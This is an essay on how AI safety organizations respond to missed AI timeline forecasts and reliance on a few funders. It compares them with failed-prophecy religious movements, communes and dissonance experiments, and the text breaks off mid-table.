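# How AI safety organizations respond to failed forecasts and dependence on a few donors

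## The organizations, their forecasts and their funders

AI safety organizations work to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Most of them grew out of the belief that AI able to match or surpass people at most intellectual work would arrive soon enough to justify spending money and careers on the problem now. People in the field use the word "timeline" for a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Timelines can be wrong in either direction. AI researchers in the 1950s and 1960s overestimated how quickly AI would progress, while forecasters in the 2020s have mostly underestimated it. Many of the nonprofits also depend on grants from a few donors, so it is hard to separate how a group handles a missed forecast from how it handles its funders.

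The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley most closely associated with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, is one of the oldest AI safety organizations. MIRI says it has warned of extinction from superintelligent AI for over two decades. The AI Futures Project is much younger and mainly produces forecasts, including the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. METR evaluates AI systems, measuring what they can do and how fast they improve. The Center for AI Safety combines research with advocacy. Grantmakers fund nonprofits in this field, and the largest grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

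Some AI companies also state a safety mission. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic because they thought OpenAI paid too little attention to safety, and many of them had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. The mission has not settled the matter inside the company. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. (Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.)

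These groups overlap a good deal. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper critical of the field, adopts Ahmed and colleagues' description of AI safety as a community with shared commitments and methods and overlapping funding networks. For example, Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in 2025, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026).

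### What a timeline decides

If a research group expects the decisive AI systems in three years, even a good project that needs ten is nearly worthless to it. The discussion under *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* on the Effective Altruism Forum follows this logic. The hope there is for a worldwide halt to the most powerful systems, long enough for people to enhance human intelligence or copy minds into computers ("uploading"). One commenter, looking for reasons to put all extra effort into the halt, first suggested that uploading is intractable on current timelines. A group that relies on too short a timeline gives up research it would have had time to finish, while too long a timeline may lead it to start research that comes to nothing.

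Forecasts also sometimes serve as credentials in hiring. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year sketch of AI's future. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes how well the sketch held up. It also reports that OpenAI hired him a year later to work on its policy team, where he could say little in public about what he expected. He left in 2024, founded the AI Futures Project and brought in Eli Lifland, a superforecaster (a person selected for a strong record in forecasting tournaments).

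How much an AI safety organization should save depends on its timeline. MIRI (2024) dropped a planned fundraiser because it held just over two years of reserves. That is a sensible amount for most charities, but the case for holding it seems weaker for one that expects the world to end within five years, because two years is a large share of the time left.

The link is clearest in public warnings. On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The update also called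 for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. Six weeks before the update, Kokotajlo had testified to a US Senate subcommittee, according to the AI Futures Project.

Public attention to such warnings rises and falls. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter in 2023 asking for a pause in AI development, but the public then moved on, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*. In *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) described attention surging again after Coxon's resignation, with the heads of AI companies themselves calling for a slowdown. A group that relied on public enthusiasm for its income would have raised less money in the years between.

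Large donors can support a group through those years, but the group then depends on them. When MIRI did hold a fundraiser, in December 2025, it aimed for $6 million. It received $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so one funder supplied nearly half of the total. A charity can carry on after losing a few hundred small donors over an embarrassing forecast, but losing a funder of that size may mean dismissing staff.

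Donors also often give partly because of a group's forecast. Urgency is a reason to give now, and a group weakens that reason if it admits that its date was too early. If it admits that the date was too late, the donor may ask why it spent the money on slow projects. Either admission also embarrasses a donor who holds the same timeline. But dependence on a few donors does not have to discourage candour. One well-informed funder can reward candour more easily than a crowd can, and may care more about a grantee's reasoning than about its dates. Finding out which effect is stronger would require checking grant records and asking the people involved.

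### How to read a forecast

Few serious forecasters name a single date. They spread their belief over many dates, and the result is a probability distribution. Take an invented forecaster who holds these views at the start of 2027 about when some AI milestone will arrive:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
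| 2030 | 10% | 62% |
| 2031–2040 | 23% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | 100% |

The mode, or single most likely year, is 2027. The median falls in 2029, when the cumulative probability of the event passes 50%. The forecaster can therefore consider 2027 the most likely year and still think there is a 75% chance that 2027 will pass without the event.

Some readers took the title of *AI 2027* for a prediction. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor quotes the team's clarification that 2027 was their modal year and that their medians ran from 2028 to 2032.

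Now let 2027 pass with no milestone. The forecaster strikes out the first row and rescales the rest, dividing each figure by 0.75. The running total at the end of 2030 is now 37/75, or about 49%, and the median has moved from 2029 to early 2031. Nothing dishonest has happened. Some retreat of the date is what the arithmetic requires, so a receding median does not by itself show that a group is making excuses. (It does not clear the group either. That depends on whether the original numbers were any good.)

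Judging whether someone's probabilities are accurate takes many forecasts. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a person is well calibrated, about one in five of the events they call 20% likely will occur. The Brier score for a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better.

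In August 2026, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave a less than 4% chance that AI would speed up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November. Lifland and colleagues estimate that METR's November report on Anthropic implied a factor of about 1.7. If that is right, a forecast of 4% scores (0.04 − 1)², or about 0.92, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. If the speed-up had not happened, the 4% forecast would have scored 0.0016. One such result proves little, because events with a 4% chance do happen. Several such misses, all with progress faster than forecast, would be evidence that the model underestimates progress.

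### The comparison with millenarian movements

For nearly two decades, scholars of religion have compared AI futurism with millenarian movements, which expect an imminent and total change of the world, often through catastrophe. Robert Geraci gave the idea its usual name, "Apocalyptic AI", in a 2008 article on books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. His more recent *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI* traces technology's promise of salvation to Christian theology and its vision of cosmic transformation.

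In *Prophetic memory*, Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026) use the methods of biblical scholarship to read posts, books and interviews by AI leaders. They find that the leaders speak like the Hebrew prophets, who warned of the end and pointed to a way through it. This is decent evidence about the leaders' rhetoric but weaker evidence about their beliefs, because the researchers define the pattern as mostly unconscious, so a speaker's denial cannot count against it.

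The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru go further. They group transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and four related outlooks under the acronym TESCREAL, and Torres calls the bundle a secular religion. Religion News Service also reports objections from two critics of the framework. The philosopher Seth Lazar finds it polemical and says it leaves out other strands in the history of AI. Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community, which grew around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong and is devoted to better reasoning, thinks it dishonest to lump people who expect AI to kill everyone with investors who expect something like another internet.

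Another complaint is that debate about AI risk draws attention away from other problems. Farrell, in *The Singularity is Nigh!*, describes "doomers" and enthusiasts for faster AI as rival sects whose quarrel pushes practical questions aside. SSRC (2026), a forum on religion and AI at the Social Science Research Council, argues that talk of a coming robot God distracts people from the consolidation of corporate power. Both criticisms could be right even if the warnings were correct.

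Thelot (2026) draws the strongest conclusion, arguing in *The AI Apocalypse* that warnings of AI doom matter less for policy than as an expression of old anxieties, because they fit a millenarian plot. The plot has six stages: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue, and a utopia.

That last step does not follow. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second. An accurate warning about a real asteroid would fit the same plot, and that would be no reason to ignore the astronomers. The fit is also looser than it looks, because Thelot takes the prophecy and the utopia largely from AI's optimists and the threat from its pessimists.

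A better argument is based on the record of failed predictions rather than on the plot. Ryan Briggs, whose case Cold Button Issues discusses, points out that people have often predicted the end or total upheaval of the world and, as far as anyone knows, have always been wrong. *Memetic Judo #1* calls this a valid but weak induction. It is weak partly because nobody could look back on a correct prediction of human extinction. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a student essay that otherwise sides with the sceptics, makes this point.

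Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replies on his blog Astral Codex Ten that a list of false alarms should be weighed against a list of dangers people ignored, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. Anyone who argues from the first list has to show that false alarms are more common. He concedes that his own side makes the same mistake when it argues for taking superintelligence seriously by citing Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. The poor record of past doom predictions is a fair reason to start out sceptical, but the evidence about AI then has to decide the question. Landau-Taylor, a critic of the doomers, also says that each prediction should be judged on its technical merits.

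Comparing AI safety groups with religious groups can help explain their conduct, because people who have given up careers, savings or friendships for a belief may respond to its failure in similar ways, whether the belief is religious or technical, true or false. The comparison's usefulness depends on how alike the situations are, and they differ in important ways.

The group in Leon Festinger's 1950s study expected a flood on a particular day, and when the day passed its members had to face the failure together. A forecast that spreads probability over many dates loses credibility slowly, so the shock should be weaker than in the classic religious cases, but evasion is also easier. Landau-Taylor's Palladium essay remarks that careful writers who speak only of possible scenarios are never publicly proven wrong, and notes that Yudkowsky deliberately gives no dates. Pessimists Archive's *Is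 AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* fairly asks by what date Yudkowsky would admit a mistake. The religious cases also offer little guidance on events that arrive earlier than forecast, which is the kind of error the AI Futures Project now believes it has made.

Outsiders can dispute a forecast that rests on published measurements, unlike a prophet's revelation, which followers cannot inspect. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) listed "huge weaknesses" in their earlier method, which extrapolated METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Nobody could say what task length would amount to fully automated coding.

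This openness is limited and may be shrinking. The largest single influence on the group's November forecast was METR's report, based on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR judged that growth in computing power did not explain Anthropic's faster progress, but the public version leaves out the specific evidence for that judgement, so outsiders cannot check it.

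A scenario with dated, concrete claims about each year also lets anyone compare it with events before the final prediction falls due. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that measured progress was slower than it had predicted. Nine months later, they concluded that AI's contribution to research was running ahead of the scenario. AI forecasters can now begin to build the kind of record that the student essay gives as its reason for trusting climate science. All 17 of the climate models it cites, published between 1970 and 2000, correctly projected warming.

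But correctly forecasting when AI gains certain capabilities would support only the timing, not the claim that such AI would escape control or kill anyone. On that claim, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers parables and no testable theory. The evidence about religious groups therefore applies least to organizations that publish checkable forecasts, and rather better to those that ask for trust in an argument.

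No single kind of evidence settles how these organizations behave. Case studies can follow a group for years after a failed prediction, but they suffer from survivorship bias because groups that collapsed left less to study. Experiments can isolate a cause, but usually with volunteers who have little at stake. Scored forecasts measure a group's accuracy, but not how it responded to its errors. Grant data show who paid whom, but not what the funder wanted or which projects people were afraid to propose. Finding that out requires testimony from people who often have a job to protect or a grievance.

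## Historical studies of religious and communal movements

Most writing on how groups react to a failed prediction goes back to one book, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They studied a small circle around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed beings from other planets sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and flying saucers would collect the believers the day before. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, pretended to believe, and waited with the members.

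Festinger, Riecken and Schachter expected failure to strengthen the group's faith, and they reported that it did. In their account, members turned most reporters away before the date and took little interest in converts. When no saucer came, Martin wrote down a new message early on December 21, saying the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members then contacted the newspapers themselves and announced that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve, in case the aliens still came.

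Festinger's explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's conduct. Somebody who has given up a job for a belief cannot easily drop the belief, but can seek reassurance by persuading other people. The theory predicts such persuasion only under five conditions, which *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) lists. Members must believe deeply, have taken steps that are hard to undo, and have fellow believers around them for support. The prediction must be specific enough to fail, and it must fail undeniably.

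### The case against When Prophecy Fails

In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), independent scholar Thomas Kelly disputes nearly all of the book's account. Kelly worked from a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers that includes the observers' field notes.

The book's argument depends on a sharp rise in recruiting after December 21, but Kelly found that the group had recruited for most of the year. In April and May 1954, Martin recorded messages telling her to spread the news. Her closest followers were the physician Charles Laughead and his wife, Lillian. Charles published her warnings in a flying-saucer magazine and announced a forthcoming book of her teachings. Festinger and Schachter's own notes describe Laughead and others working on some teenage visitors in "a vigorous attempt to sell those kids". The book also treats similar events differently depending on the date. In early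 December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, which the book presents as part of a quiet period. On December 18, she lectured an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half, which the book presents as a sign of growing zeal.

The enthusiasm did not last either. An observer who first visited on Christmas Day saw no recruiting or leadership. The group soon scattered, and the police and a probate court took an interest in its leaders. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She kept channeling messages for decades as "Sister Thedra" and attracted new followers, but Kelly found no defence of the flood prediction or the Christmas message in 24 volumes of her teachings.

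Riecken's part in the events is even more damaging. Martin called him "Brother Henry", and members begged him for guidance. Early on December 21 he made a sarcastic remark about one of Martin's messages and walked out of the house, and Laughead went with him. Riecken said that his own faith was wavering and asked for help. Laughead spoke at length about everything he had given up and said, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken then went back inside and declared that his doubts were gone. Festinger noted that Martin brightened and started writing. The result was the Christmas message. Riecken recorded that he had "precipitated" the scene in the house.

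Other observers interfered too. Elizabeth Williams told the group about an invented dream in which a glowing man saved her from a flood, and she later faked messages from space. Martin took the arrival of such strangers as independent confirmation. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their paid observers were about a third of the group's members.

Baggio and Amouroux (2026) replied to Kelly's article in the same journal in October 2026, in *When Criticism Fails*. They accept that the book may contain distortions but reject the charge that its authors misled readers on purpose. They cite five occasions in Riecken's notes when he avoided delivering or interpreting messages, and suggest that his sarcastic remark at four in the morning was a lapse caused by tiredness and irritation. They found nothing in the notes to support Kelly's statement that Riecken rejected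 Martin's earlier message as inadequate.

The five refusals make it seem less likely that Riecken was deliberately controlling the group. But all of them date from December 18 or earlier, and Baggio and Amouroux do not discuss Williams's fake messages or Riecken's announcement in January that he was the space beings' "earthly verifier", which he made so that members would sit for interviews. Riecken's intentions also matter little for understanding how groups behave, because even if he set off the scene by accident, it is poor evidence of what Martin's followers would have done without him.

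The historian Aaron Gulyas raised a different objection, telling The Debrief that the focus on recruiting is narrow and that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO belief after the prophecy failed. Kelly had already argued that Festinger's team was testing belief in Martin's specific prophecy, so believing in UFOs does not count. This disagreement affects how to score almost every later case. Laughead told the UFO magazine that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted". Kelly counts this as backing down, but someone else could just as well count it as rescuing the prophecy by moving its fulfilment to a place where nobody can check.

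Supporters of dissonance theory say that its critics attack a claim Festinger never made. QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a Psychology Today column that Cindy Harmon-Jones co-wrote, points out that the theory never said belief always intensifies after a failure or that the effect lasts forever. It adds that the theory's support comes from thousands of later experiments. That seems a fair defence of the theory, but we can still learn little from the 1954 case about how an organization behaves over years, because at best it documents a few days of renewed enthusiasm in a group that included many psychologists.

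People in AI safety have also drawn on the book. In the essay "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs", Yudkowsky argued that when events contradict a group's belief, the moderates leave first, so the people who remain are more fanatical on average. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* pointed out that the essay relies on Festinger's account, and joked that, if Kelly is right, the people who doubled down after a failed prediction were Festinger and his colleagues.

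### What later researchers saw

The longest test of these ideas took place in Missoula, Montana. Leland Jensen, a chiropractor who led a breakaway sect of the Baha'i faith, predicted that nuclear war would begin on April 29, 1980, and kill a third of humanity within an hour. Robert Balch and two students spent that night in the sect's fallout shelters. In 1983, Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins published a study of the months around the predicted date. Balch and colleagues later extended the account to 1996, using four periods of participant observation and 47 formal interviews with members.

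The sect met all five of Festinger's conditions in 1980. Members had built shelters, written pamphlets and handed out thousands of leaflets, yet they stopped recruiting after the date passed. At the first meeting afterwards, Jensen shouted at his followers to go out and teach, but nobody took a book from the large box he had brought for them to distribute. No members quit for six months, and those who eventually left usually cited quarrels over doctrine or personalities rather than the prophecy.

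Jensen and his deputy, Neal Chase, behaved much more as Festinger would have expected. They made twenty predictions of Armageddon or smaller disasters leading up to it, and followed each failure with more press releases. In 1994, after a string of misses, Chase claimed "a 100 percent track record". Their followers had meanwhile learned not to expect the predictions to come true. The night before Halley's comet was supposed to start breaking up over the earth in 1986, they held a potluck dinner at which nobody mentioned the comet. By 1996 Balch and colleagues could find only one member who still placed much emphasis on the dates. Someone who had read only the press releases would have thought that the whole sect responded to failure as its leaders did. Public statements about timelines from AI safety organizations call for the same caution, because a few leaders make most of them.

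The Missoula record also counts against evaporative cooling, at least in this sect. Staying through the failures of the 1980s had made members more relaxed about the apocalypse, and in the 1990s they took new predictions less seriously than anyone else.

Chase had predicted that a nuclear bomb would destroy New York in late November 1992. Three months later, terrorists bombed the World Trade Center with conventional explosives, and he announced that his prophecy had come true, but his followers' interest did not revive. A former official of the sect told the researchers that most people in it would be "really shocked" if a prediction came true. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that people who have sat through several false alarms stop preparing, and that their group would be badly placed if events then moved faster than it had forecast.

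Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden had studied another shelter group two decades earlier, in a paper published in 1962. Melton (1985) summarizes the study in detail in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*. About 135 Pentecostal Christians, expecting nuclear war, went underground on July 4 and stayed for 42 days. When they came out, their leader asked whether they had had victory, and they answered in unison that they had. They then reread the recorded prophecies and decided that none had actually predicted an imminent attack. They concluded that God had been testing their faith and using them to warn a sleeping world. Reporters were present throughout, but the group made no extra effort to win converts.

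Kelly cites this study as one in which neither conviction nor recruiting followed the failure. Melton's summary contradicts the claim about conviction, since members testified that the stay had strengthened their faith. They testified in front of their leader on the day of their release, so this is weak evidence of what they privately believed, but it is not evidence that their faith collapsed. Hardyck and Braden suggested that the group felt little need for converts because its members supported each other well and outsiders did not ridicule them much.

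The Jehovah's Witnesses are a much larger case. In 1970 the sociologist Joseph Zygmunt reviewed the movement's history, including its leaders' predictions for dates between 1878 and 1925. Richard Singelenberg's 1989 study examined Dutch Witnesses and 1975, when many members expected the end because the movement's publications placed the completion of 6,000 years of human history in that year. Kelly reports that both studies found that failed predictions reduced recruiting. Membership dipped briefly in the late 1970s but then rose again, and the organization now reports about nine million active members.

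The Millerites are the most famous case and the most misleading. William Miller, a Baptist preacher, calculated the date of Christ's return from the Bible. After earlier dates passed, his followers settled on October 22, 1844. Festinger's team wrote that the movement had virtually disappeared by the following spring. Melton replies that several million present-day Millerites "were not informed of this fact", meaning the Seventh-day Adventists, who grew out of the movement. Both statements are partly right, because a small remnant rebuilt the movement very successfully. Melton puts the number of Millerites at about 50,000, while the Seventh-day Adventists had roughly 3,500 members when they formally organized in 1863. Even if all 3,500 had been Millerites, they would have made up only about 7% of the original following. Other groups also descended from the Millerites, so the share who stayed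 in some form of Adventism was larger. But Melton's claim that most Millerites gradually adopted Seventh-day Adventist doctrine is hard to reconcile with these figures.

### Whether groups usually survive

For decades, most scholars of new religions have believed that groups survive a failed prophecy. Melton argues that outsiders mistake the prediction for the foundation of the group, whereas members see it as one part of a large body of belief and a shared life. In his view, a failure therefore tests the group without destroying it, and such tests "tend to strengthen" religious groups. Lorne Dawson, a sociologist of religion, reached a similar but milder conclusion in a 1999 review. He thought Festinger had overstated the importance of recruiting, but that many groups do survive.

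Kelly (2023), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that groups most often end after their prophecies fail. He attributes the usual view, that they survive, to survivorship bias. In a hypothetical set of 100 groups whose prophecies fail, 30 survive and 70 collapse within a year or two. Survivors keep archives, publish magazines and answer letters, so scholars might find half of them but only a tenth of the groups that collapsed. The literature would then contain 15 survivors and 7 failures, and a careful reviewer would report that 68% of groups survive, when the true figure is 30%.

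How much of this happened in practice? Three of the disputed cases give some idea.

Kelly says that Melton's and Dawson's reviews both treat Martin's group as an example of survival, although it broke up almost immediately. Melton's evidence is that Martin was still active and respected among people who claimed contact with flying saucers. That is true, but it shows only that her career survived. Kelly's view is more convincing, because the Laugheads seem to have been the only 1954 followers who stayed with her, and they stayed only for a time.

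Dawson listed the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, a Canadian group, as a survivor, but Kelly found that the source Dawson had used already described it as defunct. Survivorship bias does not explain this error.

Jensen's sect is harder to classify. Its branches in Wyoming and Arkansas disbanded after 1980, and attendance in Missoula dropped sharply. In 1981 the sect might have seemed likely to die out, but Balch and colleagues found it still meeting in 1996. New branches had formed in Minnesota and Wisconsin, and the 1994 membership list had 66 people in Montana and fewer than 20 elsewhere. The sect survived largely because its members stopped caring about the predictions.

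Kelly reports that of the five groups Melton cited as survivors, two fell apart at once, one lost a large share of its members and one cannot be traced. Those corrections seriously weaken the claim that groups usually survive failed prophecies, but they are weaker evidence that such failures usually cause groups to collapse. Small, intense groups often break up early whatever they predict, and Kelly himself cites the historian Greg Eghigian's observation that some flying-saucer clubs of the 1950s lasted only a few months. Nobody appears to have made the comparison needed to show that failed prophecies cause collapse, which would be with similar groups that never set a date.

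A fairer sample would contain only groups that researchers chose because a predicted date was approaching or had just passed, before anyone knew which groups would last. Among the cases here, that leaves Martin's circle, which collapsed, the Pentecostal shelter group, whose long-run fate is unclear, and Jensen's sect, which shrank and carried on. Three groups are too few to estimate how often such groups survive or collapse. In an older case, *When Rituals Fail* reports that scholars attribute the decline of the nineteenth-century Ghost Dance movement among the Cherokee to a failed prophecy. The movement's prophets had promised a hailstorm that would destroy the earth, and people lost faith when it never came.

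### Explanations and their price

In a later article that Melton summarises, Zygmunt sorted groups' responses to failed prophecies into three kinds. Groups can admit a mistake about the date, blame someone for interfering, or insist that the prophecy came true in some way. A few people instead admit the error outright.

| Response | Example | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Set a new date | Some Millerites moved Christ's return to 1854 | Fewer people accepted each new date |
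| Reinterpret the event | Hiram Edson, a Millerite, decided that Christ had entered the inner room of the heavenly temple on October 22, 1844 | The Seventh-day Adventists adopted this as doctrine |
| Blame someone | *The Watchtower*, the Witnesses' magazine, told disappointed readers in 1976 that their own understanding had been at fault | In 1980 the magazine conceded that its publishers had helped to raise the hopes |
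| Admit the error | Miller wrote, "I confess my error" | Most of his followers were not ready to give up the belief |

Groups often combine these explanations. Balch and colleagues counted seven kinds in Missoula, some of them incompatible. Jensen and Chase said at various times that the prophecy had come true spiritually, that they had miscalculated, that God had granted a reprieve, and that the whole thing had been a test. They also distinguished between prophecies, which came from God, and predictions, which rested on human research and could therefore be wrong.

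Over time the group began making excuses before the predicted dates. After 1980 members explained why the war had not come. By 1986 they were explaining in advance why the comet might not hit, and in 1993 the leaders began doing the same. Chase said before one date that he did not care whether the bombing came "today, tomorrow, or next year", since it was certain to happen. This looks a little like a forecaster's hedging, but a forecaster who states probabilities can still score badly over a run of forecasts. Chase ruled out only the possibility that the bombing would never come, which no missed date could establish.

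Kelly argues that groups that draw their prophecies from a widely accepted source, such as the Bible, fare better after a failed prophecy than groups that rely on a leader's private revelations. This is probably because believers can blame the failure on a misreading of the text, as Miller's followers could by deciding that he had miscalculated the date or misidentified the event in the Book of Daniel. Martin's followers had no such option, because the mistaken messages came from the same beings as all the others.

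The cases fit this pattern only roughly. Joanna Southcott, an English prophet who relied on her own visions, announced in 1814, aged 64, that she would bear a divine child, and she died without giving birth. According to Melton, most of her followers stayed, after a new leader explained that the child had gone straight to heaven. That leader lost his credibility when he promised that the child would return in 1820 and it did not, but a rival who set no date kept part of the movement going. Vague predictions may therefore protect a group as effectively as scripture does.

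An AI forecast based on a published method resembles the biblical cases in one respect, because if it fails, its makers can find the faulty assumption and keep the rest. This can be honest, and science normally works this way. It becomes an evasion if the group never says what result would make it give up the method.

Other activities also help a group continue after a failed prediction. Jensen's followers, who numbered fewer than a hundred, kept busy with a television show, a choir and a governing council that passed laws for the group. Balch and colleagues call this goal displacement, in which an organization replaces its original aim with easier ones. Such a group can look healthy by the usual measures of members, meetings and money even if it no longer serves the purpose for which people joined.

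### Commitment and criticism

Communes provide the best data on what holds demanding groups together, because historians know when many of them began and ended. In *Commitment and Community* (1972), the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter compared thirty American communes founded between 1780 and 1860. Nine lasted at least 25 years. Those nine made more use than the others of practices that strengthened members' commitment, such as asking them to give up pleasures and hand over property, restricting ties to outsiders and sometimes to spouses, and holding rituals and confessions that put the group before the self.

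In 2003 the anthropologist Richard Sosis and the psychologist Eric Bressler tested whether communes that demanded more of their members lasted longer, using data on 83 American communes of the nineteenth century. They counted the strict rules each one imposed, such as bans on alcohol or meat, celibacy, and limits on contact with outsiders. Religious communes with more of these rules lasted longer, but secular ones did not.

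The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in "Why Strict Churches Are Strong" (1994) that strict rules strengthen a church by driving away free riders, who enjoy the singing and the help with childcare but contribute little. The rules also make outside activities more difficult or awkward, so those who remain put more of their time and money into the church. In survey data, members of stricter American denominations attended more, gave more and took less part in secular organizations. Iannaccone added that beyond a certain point, more strictness weakens a church because it drives too many people away.

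None of these studies measured how well a group handles criticism, so the side effects of binding practices described here are inferences, though fairly clear ones. Members who give up outside friendships lose the people most likely to tell them they are mistaken. Those who have handed over savings or left a career have more to lose by admitting doubt. Laughead, who had just lost his university job, told Riecken almost exactly this. Strict demands also drive out half-convinced members. Some of them are free riders, but others are useful critics who still understand the group's arguments and are not yet loyal enough to keep quiet.

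Members of a group can keep doubting in private long after they stop doubting openly. *When Rituals Fail* cites the anthropologist Pascal Boyer's distinction between "public certainty" and "private doubt": people who rarely challenge divination openly may still know that a particular attempt can fail. In Missoula, one of Jensen's staunchest supporters told prospective members to ignore Chase's predictions, while the press releases continued. When members share their doubts only in private, their leader may be the last to learn of them.

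Communes that lasted had more time to accumulate rules, which may explain part of the link between strictness and longevity. Communes also had to feed themselves by shared labour, whereas AI safety nonprofits pay salaries and their staff don't live together, which limits the comparison. Heavy demands can also drive members away. Balch and colleagues found that more people left the Missoula sect in the 1990s because the council meddled in their private lives than because of any failed prediction.

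If the finding about secular communes carries over to AI safety, which is also secular, a group that asks its members for large sacrifices may lose criticism without lasting any longer. It could still have good reasons to ask, since some work needs people who will stay with it through years of little reward.

A habit of internal criticism does not solve the problem by itself either. The Oneida community in New York, one of the nine communities Kanter counted as successful, practised "mutual criticism", in which a member listened while others listed his or her faults. The sessions were frank and frequent, but they dealt with members' character and conduct, and the founder, John Humphrey Noyes, was generally exempt.

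## Experiments on belief and on better forecasting

Case histories cannot show whether sacrifice makes people cling to a belief, because the people who sacrifice most usually believed most to begin with. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who makes the sacrifice. They can also test remedies for poor judgment, such as training or an appointed critic, which are almost impossible to study in the religious cases.

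### Arguing for what you do not believe

Three years after *When Prophecy Fails*, Festinger published the best-known experiment on beliefs that people make sacrifices for. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) gave 71 male students at Stanford an hour of tedious work. Each student spent half an hour filling and emptying a tray of spools with one hand, and another half hour turning rows of pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then told the student that some participants heard beforehand that the tasks were fun, and that the assistant who usually told them so could not come that day. He asked the student to stand in and praise the tasks to a young woman waiting next door, who worked for the experimenters. Some students received $1 for this and others $20. A control group skipped this step.

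Afterwards an interviewer who did not know which group a student belonged to asked him to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable). The control group averaged −0.45, the $20 group −0.05 and the $1 group +1.35. Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that $20 was enough to justify a small lie, but a student paid only $1 could ease his discomfort by deciding that the tasks had not been so dull. They expected dissonance to depend on the ratio D/(D + C), where D is everything the student knew that clashed with his statement and C is everything that justified it. A larger payment raises C, which lowers the ratio and leaves the student with less discomfort to relieve.

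If this is right, an employee who took a large pay cut to join a small nonprofit should feel more pressure to believe its forecasts than one who earns a good salary there. But the evidence is weak. Each group had only 20 students after Festinger and Carlsmith discarded 11 results, seven of 27 from the $1 group and four of 24 from the $20 group. Some of those 11 students had refused the job or told the woman the truth. People who object that strongly to a lie are probably also the least likely to come to believe it, so excluding them raises the averages, especially in the $1 group, which lost more students.

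Psychologists call this design induced compliance. It became the standard way to study dissonance, although later experimenters usually offered no money and instead varied how free people felt to refuse. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) was by far the largest test of that version. Laboratories at 39 universities in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, of whom 3,822 remained after exclusions. The study was modeled on a 1983 experiment that had ten people in each group and found a very large effect, d = 2.40, where d is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within them. Reviews that pooled many such experiments had estimated the usual effect at between 0.5 and 0.8.

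In most of the laboratories, students had five minutes to write arguments for raising their own tuition fees, supposedly for a university committee. The experimenters told some students to write the arguments and reminded others that they could refuse. A third group, who could also refuse, suggested other topics for the committee to look into.

| Average | Free to refuse, argued for the policy | Told to argue for the policy | Free to refuse, wrote on other topics |
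|---|---|---|---|
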